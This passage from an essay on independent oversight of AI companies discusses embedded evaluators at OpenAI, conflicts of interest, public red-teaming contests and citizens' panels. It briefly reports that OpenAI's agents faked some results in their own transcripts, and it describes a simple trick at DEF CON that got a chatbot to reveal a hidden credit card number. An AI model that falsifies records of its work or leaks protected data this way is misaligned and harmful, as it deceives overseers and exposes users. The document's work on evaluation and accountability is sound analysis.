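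The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter lists METR's report on its pilot with the four companies as an early use of the standard. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which will let readers compare that work with other evaluations. However, an evaluator can report its conditions accurately and still have had poor access.

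Apollo Research takes a different approach in its own principles, which draw on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. It wants evaluators to try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and to report the result publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. The Forum's conditions do much less to address that last problem. A company could give an evaluator an employee's access and complete editorial freedom, and still release the model the day before the report came out.

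Auditing specialists proposed a third yardstick in January 2026, a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. A six-week review of selected tests belongs towards the bottom of this scale. Even Apollo's four months would not reach the top, since OpenAI chooses much of what Apollo sees. The scale is helpful because it ties the strength of a conclusion to the amount of checking behind it. A short audit can support a modest claim about one system, but it becomes misleading when a company cites it as proof of a broader claim.

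### The argument over access

OpenAI's critics mostly object that it promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

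OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Ahmad wrote that the evaluators were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

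Both descriptions can be accurate. An evaluator who reads a model's raw reasoning and runs saved versions of it has deeper access than outside testers usually get, but far less than an employee has, which is the comparison Altman himself chose. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet the commitment.

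EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding as a result. An inconclusive inquiry is easy to misreport, because "found no evidence of subversion" sounds reassuring even if the evaluators could barely search. Apollo's right to list the questions it could not assess is therefore very useful, provided that the list appears next to the conclusions and reporters read it.

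Full access would not guarantee good evidence, because an evaluator could fail to use it or could examine the wrong records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR could rely on OpenAI's transcripts only after checking them against a separate record. An evaluator with a staff badge and a Slack account who skipped such a check would know less about the attack than METR did.

Narrow access can still produce strong evidence about a narrow claim. If METR can freely sample the versions and transcripts from one training run, it may be able to say something definite about that run without reading anyone's messages. But it could not say whether managers had ignored a warning about the run. Slack and private conversations would be the obvious places to look for that, so Von Arx's objection is strongest when the question is more about the company's conduct than the model's.

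### Ties between evaluators and companies

Even an evaluator with perfect access may hesitate to criticise a company it depends on. The four organisations depend on OpenAI in different ways.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good outside OpenAI. Refusing that much money shows some independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the first one.

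Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally charges its clients a fair market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose that can also make a profit.

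These rules address the most blatant conflict of interest, payment for a good result, but evaluators still have an interest in being hired again. Under the Forum's first condition, Apollo could accept a fee that did not depend on its findings. But the fourth condition calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and a client's fee doesn't provide that.

Refusing payment, as Transluce does, solves only part of the problem. Donors have to cover the salaries, and the evaluator still needs the company's permission to continue. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face report, but worry about future invitations still influenced the report. Needing access that only the company can grant is therefore probably a greater threat to independence in this field than money.

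The evaluators also have a stake in the policy. Apollo argued for embedded evaluation a few weeks before becoming an embedded evaluator, and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter. They may be right that embedded evaluation is needed, and they know the subject better than most people. But an organisation that has campaigned for a programme and now takes part in it has some reason to call it worthwhile.

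OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for these assessments. Such rules can reveal a conflict or put time between two jobs, but only OpenAI can grant access to its systems, so an evaluator whose invitation is withdrawn cannot get that access from another company.

### Evaluators from the government

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies whether or not the companies invite them. It would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the proposal as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

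Government evaluators would differ from OpenAI's four partners chiefly in what they could do after a refusal. Transluce can report that OpenAI declined a request, but an official with legal authority could insist on an answer. A regulator could also act on an alarming finding about an internal model without waiting for the public to read it. Government evaluators' salaries would not depend on the company's goodwill.

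Government evaluators would have other weaknesses. Governments struggle to hire people who can earn far more in the industry, and a political leader may want to keep a finding quiet. The Air India investigators worked for the government, but that did not get the families a full account any sooner. Legal access for officials would make companies more accountable to the state. Whether it would also make them more accountable to the public depends on what the evaluators must publish and when.

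### The contracts and the lay witness

None of these schemes provides for a lay witness. The Forum wants every embedded organisation to have "deep relevant technical expertise", and OpenAI's four partners are all specialists. That makes sense for their work, since a layperson could not judge whether a test for deception is sound.

But the contracts also create a relationship between the evaluator and the company that no outsider observes. The evaluator reports on the model, the tests and its own access. It has less reason to report that it gave way in an argument, or that its staff became friendly with the people whose work they were assessing. A layperson could observe this relationship without understanding reinforcement learning.

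Removals are the clearest example. A witness with both versions of a report could compare them, note the reason OpenAI gave for each deletion, and publish the totals. The witness might report that OpenAI had asked for 14 removals, citing security for nine, trade secrets for three, and no reason for two. The witness could not tell whether a technical detail was really a trade secret, but could notice that a deleted sentence contained no technical detail, only the fact that a manager had overruled someone.

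A witness could also compare drafts of a report. METR revised its Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, and readers cannot tell whether the changes made it fairer or only softened it. A witness who had read the draft and the comments could have said whether METR weakened any conclusions and whether new evidence explained the change.

A witness would need even less expertise to monitor conversations with employees. The witness could record how many people asked to speak to the evaluators, how many of them OpenAI approved, how long approval took and whether a manager was in the room. Apollo can report a refused attestation, but it may never hear of an employee who decided not to come forward. A witness with a private telephone number might hear from that employee, though the company would have to agree that calling the number did not breach confidentiality.

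Transluce can deliver its full report to the Safety and Security Committee, but it cannot make the members read it. Without revealing the report's contents, a witness at the committee's meeting could say how long the members discussed the findings, if at all, whether they asked the company for changes, and whether they got an answer before the next model went on sale.

OpenAI would have reason to be cautious, since a witness who reads an unredacted report knows the same secrets as the evaluator who wrote it. It could reasonably require a background check and a duty of confidentiality. But if it also chose the witness, or could delete the totals from the witness's statement, the public would again have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had treated its evaluators.

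## Members of the public in AI testing

Large groups of people without specialist training have occasionally tested AI models, but they had no say in how governments should control AI. Others have discussed that question on citizens' panels, without seeing a safety test.

### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, competed to make chatbots misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Mislove (2023) describes the contest as the first public event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants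 sent an average of about 74 messages each.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which left less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. One task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. A student did this by telling the model that his name was the number on file and then asking what his name was, which required no technical skill.

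CyberScoop reported that the contest exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models then on the market. The organisers were more cautious in their own report. According to ITPro Today, they did not claim to settle how common such failures are, or how many were actually cases of a tool working as intended. The contestants were trying to cause failures, so their success rate could not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) adds that the contest covered only text, and that researchers at Humane Intelligence did not consider public red teaming a substitute for other safeguards.

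The report came out in early April 2024, nearly eight months after the contest. By then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models, so readers could not tell whether the flaws remained. The organisers also released the conversations as a dataset they called "semi-public", according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. It is unclear what the companies changed as a result.

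A second contest, at DEF CON in August 2024, required the developer to respond. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Staff from the institute's safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to the model's public documentation, and the contestant got a cash reward if it did. Contestants could therefore find out what became of their reports, although the judges were the developer's own staff.

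### The report NIST did not publish

Two months later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a smaller exercise with Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. These specialists had no more control over the results than the public had at DEF CON.

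The participants' findings went into a report that NIST never published. The public learned of it in August 2025, when WIRED ran a story about the exercise. The Decoder attributes the decision not to publish to political pressure and notes that new federal guidelines were by then calling for the same kind of testing. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant pointed out that the report had been due in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and told readers to "draw your own conclusions". The date is suggestive but does not prove why NIST held the report back.

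Participants whose results are never published can still describe their own sessions, unless they have signed an agreement not to. They can confirm to a reporter that a report exists, which makes it harder for an agency to suppress it unnoticed. But no single participant can reconstruct the total of 139 or check how the organisers counted it. Americans can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies can often withhold drafts.

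Participants have much more power before the exercise, when the organisers still need them. They could ask for the right to keep copies of their own transcripts and to publish after a fixed date. They could also ask the organisers to deposit the full results with a university or another outside body, so that no single official could suppress them.

### Eleven people and a summit

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and invited experts. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for people to have a say in how others use data and AI, thought the public should also take part, so it set up a People's Panel on AI to follow the summit from London.

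The Sortition Foundation, which organises selection by lot, chose the members at random. Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the draw reflected the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. The plan was for 12 members, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), and 11 took part. They included carers, civil servants and retired engineers.

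Their briefing took four days. They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of public events separate from the summit, questioned experts and tried AI tools for themselves. They learned, for instance, that ChatGPT at the time could not tell them the day's weather, because its training data ended earlier. They did not attend the summit, but Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes them watching recordings of its closing session.

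On the last day, the panel presented seven recommendations to people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups. Most were broad, such as a global governing body for AI and more public education. The seventh was a more specific request for AI models to have something like an aircraft's "black box flight recorder", which the AI Fringe report explains as a tamper-proof record that would stay private until investigators needed it. The panel's members had known little about AI at the start of the week, but they had identified a real weakness in the evidence. A tamper-proof record would have been useful to METR in 2026, when it discovered that OpenAI's agents had faked some of the results in their own transcripts.

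Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) reports that the panel took only six weeks from design to delivery and cost "a small amount" compared with the whole event, but gives no figure.

The panel's influence is harder to show. Two members opened a technology industry conference that December, and the group kept meeting monthly, which nobody had planned, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). But Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reports that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, was asked about opportunities for the public to be heard on subjects like AI and knew of no consultation process that would achieve this. She was speaking at a conference where a panel member also spoke. Most accounts of the panel's success come from the people who ran it. The Ada Lovelace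 Institute, a research body, funded an independent evaluation, but one of the institute's staff had sat on the panel's advisory group.

### Citizens' panels in 2025 and 2026

Later panels have been larger. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were selected. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then ran a weighted lottery that gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance.

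The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users follow good practice. Its members also wanted politicians, experts and citizens to jointly assess how well the authorities carry out a national AI strategy, and listed audits as one way to do this.

A civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, drew up guidelines for local government's use of AI. The county council will decide whether to adopt them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain set up a permanent assembly on AI and society.

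None of these panels watched a frontier safety test, and none of their published proposals would let a member of the public attend one. The Swiss proposal for audits involving citizens comes closest, but it concerns a government's strategy, not a company's tests.

### What people say they would trust

Americans do not want AI companies to be the only judges of their own models. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans who should conduct safety tests (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Three polls from 2026 covered related questions: *AI Toplines*, from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation; Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*; and a Quinnipiac University poll reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*.

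| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Should government review of advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them? | Government 62%, the companies 24% |
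| Verasight, June 2026 | Do you support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Claims Journal, September 2026 | Do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% do not |

The answers depend a good deal on the options offered. Government looks popular in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where the only alternative was the companies. When Gallup also offered independent experts, many more people chose them than chose government. Gallup's figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and some may want all three.

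The 89% support for independent review may also be less firm than it looks. When Verasight asked about a particular dispute between the government and Anthropic and let people say they did not know enough, more than half did. Many supporters of independent review have probably never had to think about who the reviewers would be.

Gallup's respondents might consider an expert less independent after reading about the expert's former employers and donors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) argues that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

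The Swiss survey found a similar order of trust. Of its 734 respondents, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. But a university ran the survey, and only about one in ten of the people contacted replied. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people would rather leave decisions about such systems to scientific organisations and government regulators than to the companies building them.

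None of the questions in the table included a lay witness as an option. The polls also don't show whether an outside review makes people trust a model or its maker more, because someone who demands an independent test might still distrust the model after it passes. To measure the effect, researchers would need an experiment like the one on election observers in Tunisia, where favourable reports made little difference.

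Trends in public attitudes are a much weaker guide. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in AI was low in June 2026 and had hardly changed in a year. METR had begun examining whole companies during that year, but probably few of the people surveyed had heard of it.

### Who may speak for the public

Supporters of selection by lot argue that it gives everyone a chance to take part and prevents interested parties from choosing the participants. The People's Panel compared its work to jury service, in which ordinary people already make decisions that change lives. An essay in Fortune (2023) argues for governing AI this way globally. It cites nearly 600 public deliberations based on random selection over 20 years and argues that people are more likely to accept the resulting recommendations.

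However, a lottery can only choose from people who agree to take part. The Swiss organisers found that their volunteers were more educated than the other people who answered the questionnaire and less likely to be on the political right. The weighted draw corrected the difference in education and part of the difference in politics. It could not correct for whatever else made one person in 40 willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

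The organisers of a panel also have to explain why anyone should listen to so few people. The public did not elect the 11 members of the People's Panel and could not vote them out. The AI Fringe report acknowledges that "no one group can speak for the entire public" and that the members did not agree on everything. Tennison and Davies believe that the people a technology affects have the moral authority to decide how it is used, so they favour many local discussions, for example in schools and hospitals. This approach suits a decision about a chatbot in a clinic, but no local group can speak for all the people a frontier model affects, who live in nearly every country.

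These objections are much stronger against a panel that sets policy than against a witness. A witness has to be independent and honest but need not be typical, because a report that staff read 40 of 300 flagged transcripts would give the same number whatever the witness's age, income or politics. A lottery would mainly stop the company from picking a friendly witness, so someone else has to run it, as the Statistical Office did when it supplied the Swiss addresses. The company would still need to exclude people who failed a security check. If it could reject any number of candidates, it would in effect be choosing the witness, so it should have to give its reasons to whoever runs the draw.

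### How much a layperson needs to know

Janet, a member of the People's Panel, recalled someone telling the panel that ordinary citizens could not understand AI. She replied that the panel could still ask what the technology was worth and whether society wanted it. Another member, Margaret Colling, told Computer Weekly that the public can form opinions on anything that affects daily life "if given the relevant information".

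They are right about questions of value, but a safety test also raises technical questions that four days of talks will not prepare anyone to answer. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding in advance how much risk a society should accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Finding out why a system failed is a bad task for an assembly because it requires speed and expertise and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would have to act at once, but within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

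A witness fits neither category exactly. Like a reviewer, the witness looks at how an institution behaves, but during the test instead of months later.

Whoever gives the briefing can also influence what people conclude. The facilitators of the People's Panel reported that several members left with fewer fears and a more positive attitude towards AI. The Swiss participants also became more favourable to AI on average, a statistically significant change. Their main lecturer was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly. The participants may simply have lost some unfounded fears. They rated the Center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject cannot easily tell when a lecturer has left something out.

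A witness to an AI safety test could work from a narrower briefing than either panel received. It would need to cover what a run is, where the log is kept, what the automatic grader does and who can overrule it. The company would have to provide part of the briefing because it knows its own procedures best. A critic of the company should provide the rest, including a list of what the company might prefer not to show, and the witness should publish the names of both.
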